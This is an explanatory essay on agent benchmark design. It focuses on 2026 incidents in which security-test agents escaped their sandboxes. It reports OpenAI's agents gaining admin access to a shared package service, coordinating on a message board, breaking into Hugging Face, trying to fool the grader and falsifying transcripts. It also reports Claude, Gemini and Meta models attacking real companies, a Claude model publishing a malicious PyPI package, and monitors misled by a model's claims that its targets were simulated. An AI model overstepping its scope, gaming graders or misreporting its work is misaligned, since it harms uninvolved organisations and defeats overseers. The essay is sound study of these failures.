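# Evaluating AI agents that can widen their own access: what it means for benchmark design

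## What does a benchmark score assume about the environment?

An agent benchmark is a standard test for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work towards a goal over many steps, for example by running commands or browsing web pages. Benchmark designers prepare a set of tasks and an environment for the agent to work in, then report the share of tasks it completes. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers and customers use them to compare models.

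A benchmark score describes an agent's performance in a known environment only if that environment stayed as the designers prepared it. For most of the short history of agent benchmarks, there was little reason to doubt that it had. This assumption became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### One run from start to finish

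Suppose a task asks an agent to fix a bug in a small program. The evaluator first starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks the agent can reach, and copies the program into it. The agent's permissions are what it is technically able to read, run, change or contact at a given moment. In this sandbox, it can run commands and edit the files in one folder, and it has no internet connection.

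The model only produces text. Software called the scaffold or harness gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model the task description, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the files. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or uses up its budget of steps, time or money. The environment is everything the agent can observe or change during the run, including files, services, networks and the tools themselves. The transcript is the record of the run.

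The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. For a repair task, it is typically a set of software tests that the agent has not seen, and the grade is 1 if the repaired program passes them all and 0 otherwise. Simple rules like this are the norm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, and finds that 28 grade by fixed rules or by checking the final state of the environment. Another seven use a language model as the judge, four mix the two methods, and one uses rubrics written by people for each task.

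The evaluator repeats all this over the whole set of tasks and averages the grades.

### The score as an expected grade

In symbols, the average estimates this quantity:

S(A) = 𝔼[ G(x, τ) ], with x drawn from T and τ drawn from Run(A, x; E, P)

A is the agent, which consists of the model and its scaffold. T is the set of tasks, and x is one task from it. τ (tau) is one run, the full sequence of actions and tool outputs. E is the environment, and P is the set of permissions. They come after the semicolon because they stay constant while tasks and runs vary. G is the grader, a rule that turns a task and a run into a number between 0 and 1. 𝔼 is the expected value, an average over both the random choice of task and the randomness in the model's behavior, since the same model can act differently on the same task twice.

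Evaluators can only estimate S(A), using the mean grade over N tasks, each run once. For pass-or-fail grades, the standard error of this estimate is √(S(1−S)/N). An agent that passes 70 of 100 tasks has an estimated score of 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 points.

Anyone who reads the result as the agent's skill in E is relying on four assumptions:

- Permissions stay as granted. P carries no time index, so the agent can reach on its last step only what the designers let it reach from the first.
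- The grader is out of the agent's reach. The agent can influence the grade only through the work. If it could edit the tests or look up the expected answers, it could earn a 1 without repairing anything, which is a form of reward hacking: getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.
- Runs are independent. Nothing that an agent leaves behind in one run turns up in another. Where this fails, the standard error above is wrong, and a late run may be an easier test than an early one.
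- The run changes nothing outside E. The formula has no term for outside effects, so an agent that repairs the program and also damages a stranger's server gets the same grade as an agent that only repairs the program.

The four assumptions are about the engineering around the test, and a score of 70% looks the same whether or not they held.

In experimental science, internal validity is the degree to which a result has the cause that the experimenter names. For a benchmark, this means that a higher score comes from a better model and not from something else in the setup. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare agent benchmarks to wind tunnels. Engineers can compare measurements of two wing profiles because they matched the airflow and the mounting, but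 the measurements guarantee nothing about untested conditions. A common objection is that a sealed sandbox gains internal validity by giving up too much external validity. Zhu and colleagues reply that fair comparison needs matched conditions, which can still be realistic. For example, a benchmark can run full copies of working websites on its own servers. That reply is sound for comparing models, but it assumes that the conditions stay matched once the agents start to act.

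### How much access benchmarks grant

How easily P can change depends on what the designers include in it. Li and colleagues sort safety benchmarks into four levels by the access each one grants.

| Level of access | What the agent can do | Example | Benchmarks, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Write replies, without tools | MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games | 1 |
| Constrained tools | Call tools from a fixed list | AgentHarm, with 104 synthetic tools | 26 |
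| Open tools | Use a broad or extensible set of tools, including running code | ODCV-Bench, with a command line | 7 |
| Planning with memory | Plan over many steps and keep state from one interaction to the next | AgentLAB, with 28 environments | 6 |

When a benchmark uses a fixed list of synthetic tools, its designers specify P. An agent that can only call a simulated email function and a simulated bank has very little access to widen. If the agent has a command line, P includes whatever the operating system and the network allow, including things the designers overlooked. The assumption that permissions stay constant is therefore safest in the first two rows, which hold 27 of the 40 benchmarks, and weakest in the other 13, which come closest to how people now use agents.

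An agent's access also affects whether a benchmark finds it safe. Li and colleagues warn that a model which is safe when it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools. They report higher rates of unsafe behaviour on benchmarks with more realistic environments than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. They also ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. A model's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on the others. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, with no statistical evidence of any agreement (p = 0.94). Some disagreement is to be expected because the benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and the comparison includes only four rankings.

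### One label for several measurements

Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem starts with the phrase "agent performance", which covers several different quantities. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The gap supports a claim about the models if both ran in the same scaffold under the same conditions. If each ran in a scaffold that its developer had tuned for it, the gap compares two complete products, and the lower-scoring product may well contain the better model. An evaluator who deliberately varies the conditions to see whether a result holds up is measuring robustness, a third quantity.

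The evaluator must therefore decide two things before scoring. The first is which components belong to the thing being compared, which Zhu and colleagues call the candidate boundary. The second is the condition policy, which sets whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies as planned. Any material difference not covered by either decision is a confound.

This scheme works when the boundary stays where the evaluator drew it. An agent that gains new access during a run changes the conditions outside the boundary through its own actions, so the same event is both an achievement of the candidate and a confound. The paper does not cover that case and leaves the extension to safety evaluations for further study.

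The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much setup alone can change a score, even when no agent oversteps its limits. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the metric compares the number of actions the agent takes with a baseline from people who were new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

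ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes its two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning state between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, so comparing that score with Astra's adapter score would wrongly put Astra ahead.

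When the earlier GPT-6 Astra came out, a comparison of its 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, circulated widely. This was a mistake, because the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Next Web pointed this out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. At maximum reasoning effort on the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain was still very large. But with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher.

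Changes made outside the big developers can have as large an effect. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. With this scaffold and the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Part of that gain comes from second attempts, because the team took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

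François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, sees "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but finds it acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is reasonable for settings that somebody chose, because readers can allow for a harness that is named next to the score. But access that an agent gains partway through a run isn't listed with the settings, so unless someone reads the transcript, that run is averaged in with the others.

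### Skill in a setting, and what the agent reaches for

The formula above treats the agent as variable and the setting as fixed. That was reasonable when agents were weak, because a model that could barely use a command line would not find a way around the setting's limits. A benchmark then tested only skill within the setting. With a more capable agent, the score can also depend on what additional access the agent tries to gain in pursuit of a high score, and whether it succeeds.

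An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to do. Its scope is what it is authorised to do, which may be narrower. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a faulty program in a sandbox that also holds an unlocked folder of old solutions. The folder is within the agent's permissions, but it is outside the scope if the instructions allow work on the faulty program only. An agent that opens the folder has then overstepped its scope without gaining any new access. Permission expansion, by contrast, occurs when an agent gains access during a run that it did not have at the start, for instance by finding a password and logging in to another machine.

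Widening access is sometimes part of the task. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a type of security test, the agent has to break into a target system and retrieve a secret string. The designers expect the agent to gain permissions inside the target, but they assume the boundary around the target stays fixed. Whether a gain in access undermines the score therefore depends on the scope of the exercise, which the evaluator has to state because it can't be inferred from the technical setup.

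The other distinction is between capability and propensity. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation tests what it chooses to do when it has several options. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes one of each. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of offensive security skill. OpenAI also built a test after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol running without the public product's safeguards. The 0% result describes how Astra behaved on OpenAI's own test. It is no evidence that Astra was unable to go beyond its scope, and the ExploitBench score is some reason to think that it could have.

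Confusing capability with propensity can make a weak agent look safe. WASP, a benchmark in the survey by Li and colleagues, plants hostile instructions in web pages and records whether agents follow them. Attacks succeeded at least in part in up to 86% of cases, and the WASP paper attributes much of the remaining protection to "security by incompetence", meaning that the agents were not capable enough to complete the attack. That protection disappears with the next, more capable model. Only six of the survey's 40 benchmarks mainly test an agent's own propensities, such as scheming or resisting shutdown.

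Propensity tests are also less reliable when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. An agent that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in ordinary use. Li and colleagues list this among the risks to human control, describing agents that act safely during evaluation but pursue other aims once deployed. In terms of the formula, the agent's conduct then depends on features of E that mark it as a test and are absent in ordinary use.

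## What happened when OpenAI's test agents reached outside systems?

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its strongest models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone in sealed sandboxes. Within six days some of them had reached the internet, organised themselves on a shared message board and broken into Hugging Face's production systems. All four assumptions behind a benchmark score failed: agents gained access during their runs, could pass without doing the task, influenced each other's runs, and did damage outside the test.

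Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote the other with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), uses the agents' transcripts and messages to reconstruct what they did. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on what the agents were trying to do and how far the agents succeeded in falsifying the record.

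### What ExploitGym asks and how it grades

An exploit uses a software bug to take control rather than just crash a program, for example by running code that the attacker has no right to run. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can turn a known bug into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks come from real bugs that developers have since fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. A separate target machine holds a flag, a secret string that the agent should be able to read only by running unauthorised code there.

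To pass, an agent must capture the flag by exploiting the assigned bug. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the transcript and decides whether the exploit used that bug or an easier route. Human reviewers labelled 58 transcripts to check this step, and a judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58.

The judge makes a large difference to the results. With two hours per task and safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly tied, capturing 226 and 210 flags. After the judge ruled out unintended routes, 157 and 120 successes remained, or 17% and 13% of the tasks. In most of the rejected runs, the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In a few, it concluded that the assigned bug could not be exploited and looked for an entirely different way in. Wang and colleagues rightly regard this as a sign of capability. It also shows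 that agents were already leaving the assigned route when they thought it wouldn't work, months before anyone gave them days to work on a task.

Some of those agents may have been right about their bugs. It is easy to check that an input crashes a program, but very hard to show that no attacker could ever use the crash to take control of the program. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and they acknowledge that some failures may come from bugs that nobody could exploit. They see an advantage in not having every exploit, because a model can't have memorised solutions that don't exist. Their runs together solved 239 tasks, and the other 659 might be hard or impossible.

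Later estimates narrow down the share of impossible tasks but are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators put it at 30–40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI found only 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever answered correctly in its internal evaluations. If at least 270 tasks are impossible, at least that many should have remained unsolved. The gap may exist because OpenAI's version of the test did not run the judge, so it would have counted a flag captured through a different bug as a correct answer. On either figure, a perfect agent that kept to the rules would score well below 100%, though the exact maximum is unknown.

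Agents often need to install software packages, so Wang and colleagues blocked all outside connections except those to a short list of package sites. OpenAI used an internal package service called Artifactory, which fetched packages for the agents so that no sandbox had to contact the public internet. Thousands of supposedly separate runs therefore shared a service they could all read from and, as it turned out, write to.

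### Warning signs from May to early July

The trouble began in training, with a different kind of task. OpenAI writes that on May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent kept trying, and although it failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, it left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note there asking whether anyone could upload it. On May 13, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

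By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from each other's notes. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, but training continued.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory, a package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it offline, and OpenAI discovered only then that they had administrator control. It rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages, and closed the flaw that had given the agents control. It resumed its security evaluations on July 7. OpenAI concedes that,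 in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

These weeks matter as much as the break-in for interpreting scores. By June 27, OpenAI had evidence that ExploitGym runs were exchanging information, so from then on it had reason to doubt any score calculated as if the runs were separate attempts.

### How isolated agents found each other

The new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved in what followed ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

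On the evening of July 8, after hours of work, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program threw away the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. It had noticed other agents' activity in Artifactory and realized it could leave text there for them to read, so it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They invented personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing each other's plans. Towards the end, after some cases of mistaken identity, they adopted cryptographic signatures.

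These 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and they were far from a random sample. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that some model had solved. They were also more likely to participate when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Evaluators use long budgets and remove safeguards to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and in this case agents were most likely to leave the test under those same conditions.

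Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. Those with little budget left agreed to risky experiments on their own sandboxes, and several crashed as a result. Others arranged for details about the grader to reach the board after their own runs had ended, and one message revealed the start of the command that ran the grader. A results table shows the same zero for an agent that wrecks its own run this way as for an agent that couldn't write the exploit.

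### The break-in at Hugging Face, and a later one at OpenAI

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

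About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They also used another organisation's security-testing application, hosted on the cloud provider Modal, as a staging post. A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

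Many of the agents recognised that they had left their scope. Some wrote in their reasoning that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular steps. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

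On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. From there they reached part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, an agent took control of the systems around its own live challenge that afternoon, and agents captured a flag about half an hour later. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity against its infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

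On July 16, Hugging Face announced a break-in without knowing who was responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the break-in to the runs. It disclosed this publicly on July 21.

### What the agents were after

The first public explanation was that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported on July 21, citing OpenAI's statement, that the models had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions. A second Fortune article (2026), published on July 29, still described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

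Wijk and colleagues came to a different view after reading the messages. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They held back because they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a judge checks how an agent obtained the flag, and they expected it to disqualify them. They described an agent that had merely seen its flag in advance as "poisoned".

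The agents were wrong about the judge. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check they believed was there. They looked for ways to replace the target software with an exploitable version, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the grader. They became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold transcripts of other ExploitGym runs or some clue to how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign by July 13 that the agents had found a general method of fooling the grader.

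To test this reading, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the main motive as understanding the grader for about 60 and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an old transcript could serve either.

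The exact proportions are therefore uncertain, but the general conclusion is well supported. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would have seemed of little use to them. ExploitGym's makers also had no complete set of exploits to steal. Most of the activity on the board in the day and a half before the attack was aimed at deceiving the grader. OpenAI's August report nevertheless repeats that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", although it also describes attempts to trick the evaluator.

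The difference matters for benchmark design because hiding the answers better can help against agents that only seek them, but does nothing about agents that study the grader and try to change its input. The published description of the judge probably kept some agents from submitting flags they had not earned, but it also gave them a reason to attack the records.

OpenAI's decision to leave out the judge made its results harder to interpret, even for agents that behaved well. A count of flags is not the same as the count of successes that Wang and colleagues published, and for GPT-5.5 the two differ by 90 tasks. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so it remains unclear how many passes in these runs were false.

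### Falsified transcripts

Evaluators who doubt a score normally check the transcript, but some of these transcripts were also false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and around half did under a looser definition.

All the falsification they found was small and easy to spot, because the agents were only testing whether the method worked. They found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript. Their search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7%, and more careful falsification would be harder to find. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the automated grader, not the people at OpenAI.

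OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The two accounts could both be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, but OpenAI does not say that they do. Until it does, the investigators' finding deserves more weight because they describe specific entries in which the recorded output was false.

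The agents did not tamper with their written reasoning and discussed their plans in it quite openly, which is largely why anyone could reconstruct the episode. The evidence therefore depends on a habit that future models may not share.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. When they traced a sample of board messages back to their writers, they realised that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI put the share at roughly 30% and then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90% of the board's activity between July 7 and July 13.

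Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive when it gave malicious code an innocent label. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them deliberately.

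OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, and the dates it chose left out the training incidents in May and the events of July 19. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and the investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI commented on drafts of their report and could remove any non-public information. The removed details include the size of the agents' budgets, which matters because larger budgets made agents more likely to join the board.

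The obvious objection is that a company under investigation should not decide what investigators may examine or publish. The press also covered what was missing. The headline for Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, included the phrase "what OpenAI still hasn't disclosed". Investigators who depend on voluntary access also have a reason to be gentle with the company that grants it.

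Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they point out. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They write in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.

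This reply does not remove the objection, but it helps readers decide which findings to rely on. The pressures all pushed towards a milder report, so they cannot easily explain the findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts. The reassuring findings that no agent rewrote its past records and that agents hardly ever tried to deceive humans are weaker, because they rest on searches by an AI model that tended to give charitable interpretations, over a period that OpenAI chose.

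### What OpenAI says about its training

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also acknowledges that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded.

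Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Consistent with this, when OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning from the training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had increased as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. OpenAI thinks the model picked up this habit from legitimate training with a tool for working in teams, then continued it in settings where the tool was absent. The main model was also in training during the weeks when the first message board existed, so it had probably encountered the idea of leaving notes in Artifactory before July.

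This part of the report is persuasive because it goes against OpenAI's interest, but it undermines the description of the incident as rare. An accidentally impossible task, a shared package service and notes from other agents had already occurred together in May. By July, mostly the scale had changed, and the model had received more practice.

OpenAI also argues that its public products would have behaved differently. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the same kind of test used the scaffold and instructions from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This is encouraging for customers, but it also shows how strongly the behaviour depends on the setup. A test that removes a product's safeguards to measure maximum skill is therefore a poor guide to how often the finished product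 would overstep its scope. OpenAI has since tightened its test infrastructure and, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, is using more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning.

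## What do agents do when a test is connected to the real internet?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw in a package service to reach the internet. In several other security tests in 2026, the connection was already open, either by mistake or because the evaluators intended it. The agents kept to the exercise in most of those runs, but in a few they attacked people and companies unconnected to it.

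### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the filters that block dangerous security work were off. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

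Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which had to find a user's name in the chat application of a made-up company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. The attack ended only when the company's server stopped responding. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that the model recognised the system as real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason.

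Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, expecting its fictional target to install it. Opening an account there took more than a thousand actions, including attempts to get money for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 were security companies' scanners. The model used credentials from one of these systems to enter a company's live database and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

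An unreleased research model lost its target when the test automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, it mistook neighbouring machines on the network for other contestants' targets and broke into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In the earliest case, from January, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold kept the quit command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, read one person's private information there, and continued until its budget ran out.

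In all seven runs, the designers were wrong about the agent's permissions before the agent acted. The agents then expanded those permissions with passwords and other credentials they found. The four Opus 4.7 runs may not have been independent, because on the real company's site the model came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

### How Anthropic found them

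Anthropic began its search on July 23 with 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and it had identified three incidents by the next day. The AI agents it used to pick out the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, and found the January incident among the missed runs.

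It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-security evaluations and training runs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This result is much stronger than the first search's, but it depends on a language model's judgement, which can fail. In Anthropic's own tests, a monitor also built on a Claude model flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search did catch this incident, which Anthropic already knew about, but it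 might have missed a similar unknown one. Anthropic could not rely on victims to report such a case, since the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

### What made the models stop

Anthropic used resampling to find out why the models had carried on. In resampling, researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, edit what the model has just read, and let the model continue many times. If the model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it stop more often.

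Evidence that a system was real mostly did not stop Mythos 5. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, stronger evidence raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet ended the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

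The table shows the share of continuations in which each model went ahead. For Opus 4.7, the share includes continuations in which it only read pages or data on the company's site.

| Model and decision | Transcript unchanged | More signs that the system is real | Explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | About 45% | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
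| Opus 4.7, about to engage the real company | 69% | 67% | 23% after a notice on the site forbidding access; 0% after a note from the operator |
| Research model, having just seen a real company's name | 94.5% | Not tested | 0% after a sentence in its own reasoning that the system was real |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given that authorisation, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. It raised the question of ownership or permission without prompting in only 1.5% of the reruns.

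The research model's decision to stop looks like luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. But with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence it dismissed. Copies of the model, each shown a single tool output from the incident without the history, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly read the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Momentum seems to explain part of the difference. A reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it.

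Each continuation starts from a history in which the model is already heading towards the harmful action, so these percentages don't estimate the chance of an attack in a fresh run. They also depend on a Claude model, which invents the replies from outside systems in the longer continuations, and on another language model, which does the grading. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. Those comparisons show that what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. This makes it hard for evaluators to tell from a transcript whether an agent knew it had left the test.

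### Meta and Google

Other developers used Irregular's tests and had similar incidents. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the company's internal systems.

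Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. The exercise again used a fictional company that shared its name with a real one (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, the day *The Wall Street Journal* published its report on them.

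### When the evaluator opens the connection on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It switched off the developers' security filters for the same reason. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs.

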